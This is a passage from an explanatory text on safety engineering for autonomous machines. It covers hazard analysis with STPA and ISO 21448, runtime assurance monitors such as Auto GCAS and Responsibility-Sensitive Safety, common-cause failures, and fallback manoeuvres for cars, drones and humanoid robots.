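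In Stage 2, the developers derive hazards from the scenarios. They break each crossing into steps and look for points where the robot has to choose an action. At each point, they combine the true state of the aisle, the state recorded in the robot's world model, and the available actions. A person is either present or absent, the world model either contains a person or does not, and the robot has four possible actions, so there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. The table shows seven of them.

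| Person in the path? | Person in the world model? | Robot's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continues more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Steers around the person | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stops and waits | Unexpected stop, and a truck behind may hit the robot |
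| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

The robot has detected the person in two of the collisions, so better sensors would not prevent those two. The developers use the table to write hazardous scenarios in a fixed form that combines the task, the state of the surroundings and the decision: "The robot is crossing the aisle, a person is standing in its path, and the robot continues at its current speed." They leave out the world model because an error in it is only one possible cause of the collision. The scenario stays on the list whether the robot missed the person or detected the person and made a bad decision.

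In stage 3 the developers state how the whole robot must behave to prevent these scenarios. One requirement might be that "when a person is in its path, the robot shall stop before reaching them." At this point they do not mention brakes or cameras. They also need a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE leaves to others. They can also define a reduced operating domain for when something goes wrong, such as a lower speed limit after a long-range sensor fails.

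Stage 4 divides the requirement among the parts, and this division has to account for the spill. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and apply the brakes, and can slow by only 0.75 metres per second squared on a wet floor. It covers 0.3 metres before braking and 1.5²/(2 × 0.75) = 1.5 metres while braking, so its sensor must detect people from at least 1.8 metres away. If the only affordable sensor works reliably up to 1.2 metres, the developers have to change the design, for example by lowering the top speed to 1.2 metres per second, at which the robot needs 0.24 + 0.96 = 1.2 metres to stop.

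The arithmetic is easier than preserving the meaning of a requirement, which can change as it passes from one team to the next. For example, "a person" in the requirement for the whole robot might become "a moving object at leg height" in the sensor's specification, which leaves out a worker kneeling to tie a shoelace. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to explain why each detailed requirement preserves the purpose of the original, and they warn that the gap in meaning can be especially large for autonomous systems.

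### Functional insufficiency and the emergency-scene letter

A robot that overlooks a kneeling worker may have no broken parts. Engineers using ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that would disturb it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are unsafe even when they work as designed.

The international standards body ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A car has a specification gap if its designers did not specify what an uncommon road sign means. It has a performance limit if its emergency braking system misidentifies a roadside sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the error. Engineers can look for such conditions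 even if they cannot inspect the inner workings of the recognition software.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the warehouse robot, they might look like this:

- **Known and safe:** a worker stands upright in a well-lit aisle, and tests show that the robot stops.
- **Known and unsafe:** the robot fails to detect a kneeling worker, and the developers have seen this in a test.
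- **Unknown and unsafe:** a worker carries a large mirror that confuses the lidar, and nobody has thought of this.
- **Unknown and safe:** a child's balloon drifts down the aisle, and the robot would stop for it, although nobody has checked.

Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas, the known and the unknown. They can fix a known problem by improving the design or restricting where the robot works. They need exploratory tests, long trial runs and reports from the field to find unknown problems. Discovering a problem moves it into the known area but does not make it safe.

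A 2026 dispute over driverless taxis shows why the distinction matters. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Some vehicles had driven straight into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency and wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo, which operated driverless vehicles in 11 US cities, as the obvious target.

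Morrison seems right to put emergency scenes in the known and unsafe area. A company that runs taxis in a city can expect them to meet fire engines, so it cannot treat each incident as an unforeseeable accident. Making the computers and brakes more reliable, as ISO 26262 requires at level D, would not help a vehicle that is working as designed but does not recognise a flare. The letter does not give the frequency of the failures or the distance the vehicles had driven, so it cannot show whether they were worse than human drivers in this respect. It also combines problems that need different repairs. Failing to recognise a flare is an error in understanding, but a car that detects an ambulance and stops in front of it may have made an error in deciding, which a better camera would do little to fix.

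NHTSA told autonomous vehicle developers to focus immediately on their vehicles' interference with first responders and planned to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, although it said in its letter that it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

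### Control loops with no human in them

Analysts can also search for hazards by studying who or what controls the machine. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to an actuator, such as a brake, and sensors report the result back. Brewer and colleagues explain the method's premise that a system becomes hazardous only when a controller issues an unsafe command or fails to issue a necessary one. No part has to break for this to happen, so STPA can reveal functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

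The analysts first list each controller's commands and ask how each command could be unsafe. The warehouse robot's controller might not send "stop" when a person is in the path, or might send it too late. It might release the brakes while the person is still there, or stop the robot in front of a fast-moving truck. Whether a command is dangerous depends on the context, so Brewer and colleagues check each command in every combination of relevant conditions, using six guidewords for the ways it could go wrong. If the conditions are whether a person is present, whether the floor is wet and whether a truck is following, there are eight contexts and 48 checks for a single command.

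They then trace each unsafe command to its possible causes. A late stop might come from a dirty lens, a delayed message, worn brakes or software that mistakes the worker for a shelf. Brewer and colleagues use 26 guidewords for this step and base safety requirements on the causes they find.

The diagram of a supervised machine has a second controller above the software, a person with an independent view and a stop button. Removing that person removes a source of information as well as commands. If a dirty lens hides a worker, it causes the dangerous command and also hides the evidence that the command is dangerous. A supervisor might have seen the worker directly, but without one, all the controller's information comes through the same lens.

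The change can also make a previously safe command unsafe. The lane-centring study considers the driver's attentiveness when analysing the command that switches the system off. Switching off may be reasonable if the driver is ready to steer, but it is dangerous if the driver is reading. In a driverless car nobody is ready to steer, so switching off is no longer a safe response and the designers have to provide another one.

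STPA therefore requires analysts to reassign each task that the person used to do. In the warehouse, a separate sensor could check the aisle, or maintenance staff could clean the lens every morning. Cleaning is also a control loop, but it is too slow to help if somebody splashes the lens at noon and a worker steps out a minute later.

### Why nobody can prove that the list is complete

All these methods produce lists, and a hazard missing from the list gets no rating, requirement or test. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers cannot list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Even so, the model safety argument in their guidance includes the claim that developers have identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly". The supporting evidence, which comes from reviews, simulations and field data, can reveal missing scenarios but does not prove that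 none remain.

STPA has the same weakness, although its tables look exhaustive. The 48 checks cover every combination of three conditions, but someone chose those conditions. If nobody thought of low sunlight shining through the loading door, none of the checks includes it. If road hazards are as heavy-tailed as Koopman and Widen suspect, such gaps could matter a great deal.

One answer is to simplify the surroundings. A warehouse manager can keep visitors out, mark crossings and have spills cleaned up, which removes many scenarios without anyone having to imagine them. Where this is possible, it is probably the most dependable approach. A taxi company can choose which streets to serve, but it cannot control who walks on them, and its cars must also detect when they are leaving the ODD.

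Developers can also write requirements that cover whole classes of event. Osborne and Hawkins point out that, at least at first, their robot only needs to detect objects, not classify them, to keep a safe distance. A robot that stops for anything solid in its path will stop for a stepladder or a worker in a carnival costume, even if neither is on the list. The rule works only if the sensors detect the object and stopping is safe, which it may not be in front of an ambulance.

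Combining methods helps with some of the remaining gaps. Brewer and colleagues used STPA alongside a hazard and operability study, in which analysts take each function and ask what would happen if it delivered too much, too little or nothing at all. They allowed for an extra step to reconcile the results if the two methods identified different hazards. Differences show what one method missed, but agreement is weaker evidence because the same team may have the same blind spots when using both.

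Finally, developers can accept that the list will miss some scenarios and prepare for them. ISO's standard includes monitoring after release so that developers can add what they learn from incidents to the list, but those lessons come too late to prevent the first incident. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want autonomous systems to be resilient, or able to adapt safely to events that nobody planned for. A developer who takes this advice can claim that unlisted scenarios are rare enough to accept and that the machine has a safe response even when it cannot tell what is in front of it. This is more modest than claiming that the list is complete, though the claim about rarity needs separate evidence about the remaining risk.

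## Independent monitors that overrule the main controller

A safe response only helps if something triggers it in time, and the main controller may be the part that has gone wrong. Engineers can therefore add a simple backup controller and a monitor that can switch to it without waiting for approval, an arrangement called runtime assurance. It can brake in an emergency as a driver would, but without a driver's understanding of why braking is necessary.

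### How the switch works

A runtime assurance system has four parts. The main controller performs the machine's main task, such as driving a robot across a warehouse, and may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The backup controller performs a much simpler action, such as braking in a straight line. A monitor tracks the machine's speed, position and surroundings, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors and brakes.

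The timing of the switch is the difficult part. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore can't wait until the machine breaks a safety limit. It has to keep the machine within a smaller set of states, the safe set, from which the backup can still prevent the harm. For a machine that can stop safely, the condition is:

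speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance to the obstacle

The delay covers sensing, computing and switching. The warehouse robot from the earlier example, travelling at 1.5 metres per second on a wet floor, needs 1.8 metres. Suppose its monitor runs ten times a second and a person is standing 2 metres ahead. In each cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command, in this case to continue at the same speed.
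2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the robot at the next check, which is 0.15 metres further on.
3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the robot from there. At 1.85 metres it could, so the command goes through.
4. In the next cycle the same command would take the robot to 1.7 metres, which is too close. The backup takes over at 1.85 metres, and the robot stops 5 centimetres short of the person.

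A real robot would need a larger margin because its distance readings contain errors and the person might walk towards it, but the same reasoning applies. If the robot starts in the safe set and every command the monitor allows keeps it there, the backup always has a safe action available. This is true however the main controller chooses its commands, so developers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof, as long as the machine, its backup and its limits have not changed.

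Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to carry out the third step. Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. This makes the check fast, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines and often produces a smaller set than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. This works better in changing surroundings, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Simulation also allows engineers to use an unverified backup planner, because the monitor checks each escape plan before relying on it. If the planner fails to produce a new plan, the machine follows the last one that passed.

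The rule also has to cover the return of control. If the main controller regains control as soon as the robot is back in the safe set, the robot may head for the person again and jerk between driving and braking. One remedy is to keep the backup in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition. Another is to replace the switch with a filter that changes the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a swarm of small robots, uses such a filter to prevent collisions because checking every submission beforehand would take too long.

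### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea comes from control engineering. In 1998 Seto and colleagues proposed the name "Simplex architecture" for it, and in 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aerospace and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". This history appears in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped revise the aviation standard of that name. The standards body ASTM published the first edition of the standard in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers this approach, known as runtime assurance, as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe.

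Aviation authorities expect evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and tested each piece of software, but a neural network or an off-the-shelf car component may not come with any. An independent monitor is attractive in such cases because, under the approach that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the evidence has to cover the monitor, the switch and the backup instead. All three must meet the assurance level that the main controller would have needed. If a failure of the main controller could destroy the aircraft, the monitor needs the most demanding level.

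For every condition in which the main controller will operate, the approach also requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's main controller can fly at 30 metres per second, but engineers have shown that the backup works only up to 25. They must then improve the backup or restrict the drone's operational design domain to speeds of 25 or below.

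An experimental cargo aircraft at the German Aerospace Center uses an independent monitor to enforce a geofence, a boundary stored in its software. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the monitor terminates the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Such a monitor needs little data beyond the aircraft's position.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-documented system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes over from a human pilot. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" when the jet was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled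 it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The instructor understood the problem and knew the remedy, but could not move the other jet's controls. By the time the student woke during the dive and started to pull up, Auto GCAS had already acted, according to an Air Force account by Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

Auto GCAS works in four steps:

- **Trajectory prediction.** The system continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if the recovery started now.
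- **Terrain comparison.** It compares this path with a profile of the ground ahead, drawn from elevation data stored on board, and adds a safety buffer.
- **Trigger.** When the predicted path touches the buffered profile, the autopilot takes over.
- **Recovery.** The jet rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at about 5 g until it will clear the terrain. The pilot then gets control back.

A rough calculation shows how much height the recovery needs. If the roll takes one second, a jet diving at 200 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees loses 141 metres before the pull begins. During a 5 g pull, about 4 g is left to bend the flight path after subtracting gravity, so the jet follows a circle with a radius of roughly 1,000 metres and loses another 293 metres before it levels out. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 434 metres above the ground, and each tenth of a second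 of delay adds 14 metres.

Starting much earlier would be safer but would annoy pilots who are flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example, that means no more than about 212 metres above the minimum height. The system therefore has to wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, while still leaving enough height to recover.

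The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

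*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier AFRL article reports 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its count.

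Calling an Auto GCAS activation a save assumes that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but pilots sometimes recover without the system. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that lacked it, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, and woke in time after repeated radio calls. Auto GCAS triggers so late, however, that few of the pilots it rescued can have had more than a second or two left. The record of saves is therefore good evidence that the recovery works. It is weaker evidence about missed activations, which would appear in accident reports instead. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground, a type of accident that accounts for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities.

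The US Navy also plans to put Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of its F-16s when they are about to crash.

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds, but a backup can also finish the flight. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a report that a twin-engine Beechcraft landed itself in Colorado after its pilots reported losing cabin pressure. Its Autoland system had activated automatically. A backup that lands the aircraft has to do far more than one that only pulls up, so it is harder to verify.

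### A safe following distance for cars

A monitor for road vehicles needs assumptions about how other people drive, because the car in front may brake suddenly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out such assumptions in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems.

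RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a collision. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. The aim is that the car never causes a collision and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind, for which the minimum distance is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

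Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it has reached 21 metres per second, and 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 40.4 metres, close to the two-second gap many learner drivers are taught.

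| Change to one assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m |
| Front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 | 43.2 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it will not hit the front car resembles the argument for the warehouse robot. The rear car is safe until the gap reaches the minimum, which is defined to be long enough for the response to prevent a collision.

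When two cars head towards each other in the same lane, the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. If each car responds and brakes like the rear car in the example, they need a gap of 131 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS model, contains separate safety theorems for following and oncoming cars. The theorems assume that a car comes to a full stop before it changes between forward and reverse.

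A car can obey the rule exactly and still crash if one of the formula's assumptions is wrong. The formula assumed that the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9. If the front car were such a Volvo and braked fully, a car following at the required 40.4 metres and braking at only 4 metres per second squared would hit it at about 17 km/h.

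Assuming that the vehicle in front can brake harder would prevent this but lengthen every gap. At the extreme, the car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, because the choice determines what drivers may expect of one another. That seems right, since a company choosing alone would have a commercial reason to prefer shorter gaps.

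### Recent tests with learned controllers

Runtime assurance is most useful for controllers that learn from data, because these are the hardest to verify. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies a Simplex design to mobile robots that follow a path. Its main controller is trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded examples of good control. The design has several candidate backup controllers instead of one.

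Each backup has a region of attraction, a set of states from which it can reliably bring the robot back under control. The researchers identified these regions at design time. While the robot is running, the system combines them into a safe region that suits the situation, and it can switch from one backup to another. This is meant to give the learned controller as much freedom as possible, since a badly fitting region would force the monitor to intervene early. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the design also protected them from the learned controller's errors. These tests support the safety proof but can't replace it, because they cover only the faults that someone thought to inject.

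*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers errors in high-level commands, such as which lane to take. Its main test compared several designs while random faults corrupted these commands to a simulated car. A monitor that checked only the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to keep the car on its assigned mission, because a car can keep a safe distance from other road users while driving into a lane that is closed to it. The proposed design adds a second monitor, which checks whether each command is admissible before the car acts on it.

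A small follow-up replaced the rule-based source of commands with a neural network that had already learned motorway driving by trial and error. Its five possible commands were to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The rest of the control system and the monitor stayed the same. The network could not cope with the faults on its own, and the benefit again came from checking its commands. The follow-up tested only one ready-made network, but the result fits the theory that the protection should not depend on what produces the commands.

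A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers give it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes deriving the monitor's checks from the same safety obligations that guide the rest of the design. This would help keep the monitor consistent with the design, but any obligation missing from the design would also be missing from the monitor.

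### Shared blind spots and common causes

A monitor that relies on the main controller's model of its surroundings will repeat the controller's mistakes. In the Tempe crash, a monitor using the software's prediction of the pedestrian's path would have let the car continue almost until the impact, however carefully engineers had verified the monitor's braking rule.

Fighter jets have a similar weakness. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked whether the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which the jet did not yet have, would have saved it. A former F-16 instructor interviewed for NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against assuming so, because Auto GCAS takes data from the jet's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

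Wrong data can also make a monitor dangerous. If an F-16's navigation system misreported which way up the jet was, Auto GCAS might roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore included checks on the incoming data, such as whether a value is plausible and whether each component is still sending its regular "heartbeat" signal. Boeing's MCAS, by contrast, could move the controls without checking a second source, and it acted repeatedly on data from one faulty sensor.

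The usual safeguard is redundancy, which means giving the monitor its own sensors, computer and power supply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. If each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of a dangerous miss in a given hour, and the misses are independent, both will miss in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Developers could then test each subsystem separately against the much easier target of one dangerous miss in 30,000 hours.

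The difficulty is that the subsystems may not be independent. If just 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both subsystems, such as thick fog, a voltage drop or a gap in shared training data, both will fail together about once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as if their misses were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third subsystem with the same weakness would hardly change the figure, because the shared cause would affect all three.

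Two redundant computers that compare results can detect that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Three can outvote a faulty one. Voting protects against a broken chip, but if all three run the same software, they can all make the same mistake, such as misreading a kneeling worker as a box. Protecting against design errors requires different designs, such as a radar with a simple distance rule alongside cameras with a neural network. Even then, separate teams may overlook the same hazard if they work from the same list of hazards.

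Uber's test cars had an independent second system, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off, partly because of possible radar interference. A monitor designed to be independent therefore has to remain so when it is installed in the same vehicle as the main controller.

### Interrupting too often

Separate sensors can also disagree, so the car needs a rule for when to brake. If it brakes whenever either subsystem detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer people but also brake for the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms rare, but a miss by either one then prevents braking.

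Even a very low error rate can cause frequent unnecessary braking across a fleet. Suppose a monitor runs ten times a second and wrongly triggers the brakes once in a million checks. One car would brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 360 times a day, sometimes with another vehicle close behind.

People respond to such interruptions by weakening the protection. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Uber added a one-second delay before hard braking because of the same concern. A driverless taxi has no pilot to switch off the protection, but its developer can loosen the thresholds for the whole fleet overnight.

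How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive the interruptions are. Lift doors can reopen needlessly many times a day, because being caught in a door is much worse for one person than a short wait is for everyone else. Auto GCAS has two settings for this reason. The normal one uses larger safety buffers, and the other reduces them for low-level flying, which gives less protection. A better-fitting safe set, as in the work of Jäger and colleagues, can reduce interruptions without reducing protection, but only as far as engineers can predict the machine's behaviour more accurately.

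### What the guarantee covers

A mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the machine, and real machines deviate from their models. Tyres wear, loads shift and wind pushes aircraft off course. Engineers can allow for this by giving each disturbance an upper limit, such as the strongest expected gust, and requiring the backup to work for every disturbance up to that limit. The guarantee then holds for ordinary variation but not for a stronger gust. Raising the limits makes the guarantee cover more disturbances, but it also shrinks the safe set and makes the monitor intervene earlier. Developers therefore have to weigh false alarms against coverage when they set the limits.

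Limits can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at once. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Another aircraft nearby makes the choice harder.

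Engineers also have to verify the monitor itself. Supporters of Simplex argue that a short switching rule and a preplanned manoeuvre are simple enough to verify thoroughly. This is broadly convincing for the rule, but less so for the sensors it relies on, especially if detecting a person requires machine learning. Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

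When a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on fails, Auto GCAS stops intervening and the pilot flies on without it. A driverless car can't carry on unprotected after its monitor fails, so the failure has to trigger a fallback while enough of the car still works to carry it out.

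## When stopping is not safe

Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task as intended. For a slow warehouse robot, braking to a stop is usually enough. A car, an aircraft or a two-legged robot can cause new harm if it stops in the wrong place or the wrong way.

### Five steps from detection to recovery

Suppose a stone cracks the main forward sensor of a driverless car on a motorway. The fallback then has five steps:

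1. The car detects that it cannot continue, ideally before it needs the missing data.
2. It chooses an end state that it can still reach. The shoulder is safer than the lane, but only if the remaining sensors can confirm that the way there is clear.
3. It gets there, avoiding other traffic on the way.
4. It stays there, with the brakes on, the hazard lights flashing and enough power to keep in contact with its operator.
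5. People recover it, by towing it, driving it away or checking that it can safely resume.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) covers the middle of this sequence. The standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car can begin a manoeuvre to reach this condition when something has failed, when it may be about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), or when a driver has ignored a takeover request. The aim is the safest achievable stop, which is seldom the quickest, and the car may break a traffic rule to achieve it. Collision avoidance keeps running during the manoeuvre, and the system cannot return itself to normal driving once the manoeuvre has started.

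The standard does not cover the first step, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many events that might start a fallback. This is a large gap, since a well-tested manoeuvre does not help if the car never begins it.

### Where a car can stop

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for the UN rules on automated driving. The guidance gives four examples of where a car might end up, ranked here from least to most demanding.

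| End state | What the car must still be able to do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brake and hold its course | Traffic behind may hit it, and it blocks the lane |
| Stop on the shoulder | Find a clear path and change lanes | Fast traffic passes close by |
| Leave the motorway | Drive on, perhaps for kilometres | The fault may get worse on the way |
| Reach the nearest parking place | Handle junctions and pedestrians | The car drives furthest in a weakened state |

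The danger of an in-lane stop depends mainly on the speed of the traffic behind. Suppose a following driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an unexpected obstacle at night, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. This driver needs 51 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 134 metres from 100 km/h. On a quiet street, an in-lane stop may be acceptable unless an ambulance needs to get past. Stopping on the shoulder can also block emergency vehicles, which use it to bypass congestion.

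A car needs several end states because the fault that triggers the fallback may also remove the abilities that the fallback requires. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of degradation. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, described its own hierarchy in a filing to a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). It sorted faults into five degraded states, from mildest to most severe. In the first, the car finished its shift, and in the second it completed its trip under tighter limits and went back for repair. In the third, it pulled over to the side of the road. In the fourth, a backup system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, after a total loss of the main driving system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

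The most badly damaged cars thus stop in the most dangerous places. Redundant steering, sensors and power supplies help because they let a car reach a safer place after a component fails. The car may also have to change its plan on the way, for example if it loses the sensor that watches the next lane while heading for the shoulder. ISO's framework allows for such changes. If the driving system can't control the car at all, a separate vehicle function has to stop it.

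### Aircraft that have to keep flying

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight the way a car can stop in its lane. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low. For both, fallback normally ends with a landing, and the aircraft has to reach the landing site using whatever systems still work.

For an aircraft with a remote pilot, a typical trigger is lost link, the loss of the radio connection through which the pilot controls it. The operator programs the response before take-off. The aircraft might circle for a set time in case the link returns, then follow a planned route home or to another landing site. As a last resort, it may end the flight over ground where nobody is likely to be hurt. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear only if they know where this one will go, so a simple route that everyone knows in advance may be safer than an otherwise better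 one that the aircraft works out for itself.

The system must also be able to reach its end state. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second loses its link 6 kilometres from base, with a headwind of 5 metres per second on the way back. The return takes 10 minutes, or 12 if the drone first waits two minutes for the link to recover. If the headwind rises to 10 metres per second, the flight alone takes 20 minutes. The drone needs to recalculate its reserve as the wind changes and, if the reserve won't cover the return, head for a nearer site while it can still reach one.

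A fixed response can also be wrong for the system's location. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that severe weather blows out to sea and out of contact with its base. An instruction to land immediately would put the drone in the water, though it might be sensible over fields. They also describe a satellite, which may spend long periods out of contact and cannot stop or land. Instead, it has a "safe mode" of basic behaviours, such as turning its solar panels to the sun, pointing its antenna at the ground and listening for commands.

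### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is a common way to stop a factory machine. A robot arm bolted to the floor can then hold its position with mechanical brakes, but a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", as a safety engineer says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Some of these robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

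If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a rigid pole of length *L*, its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 7.3 metres per second, or 26 km/h, and the robot may hit anyone within 1.8 metres. If it kneels first, so that its head is 1.2 metres up, the speed drops to about 5.9 metres per second and the reach to 1.2 metres, but kneeling requires power and working joints.

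Manufacturers are trying different solutions. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that if, for example, a knee joint stops responding, its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and collapses onto itself if it cannot. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling while everything still works should be easier than controlling a fall after a failure, but it interrupts the robot's work whenever somebody comes near. Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

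There is no finished international standard for such machines. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* describes the project to write one, ISO 25785-1, which ISO approved in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish it in about May 2028. They struggled to define a humanoid because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so the project covers "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, meaning any that need active control to stay upright. These include four-legged and balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids.

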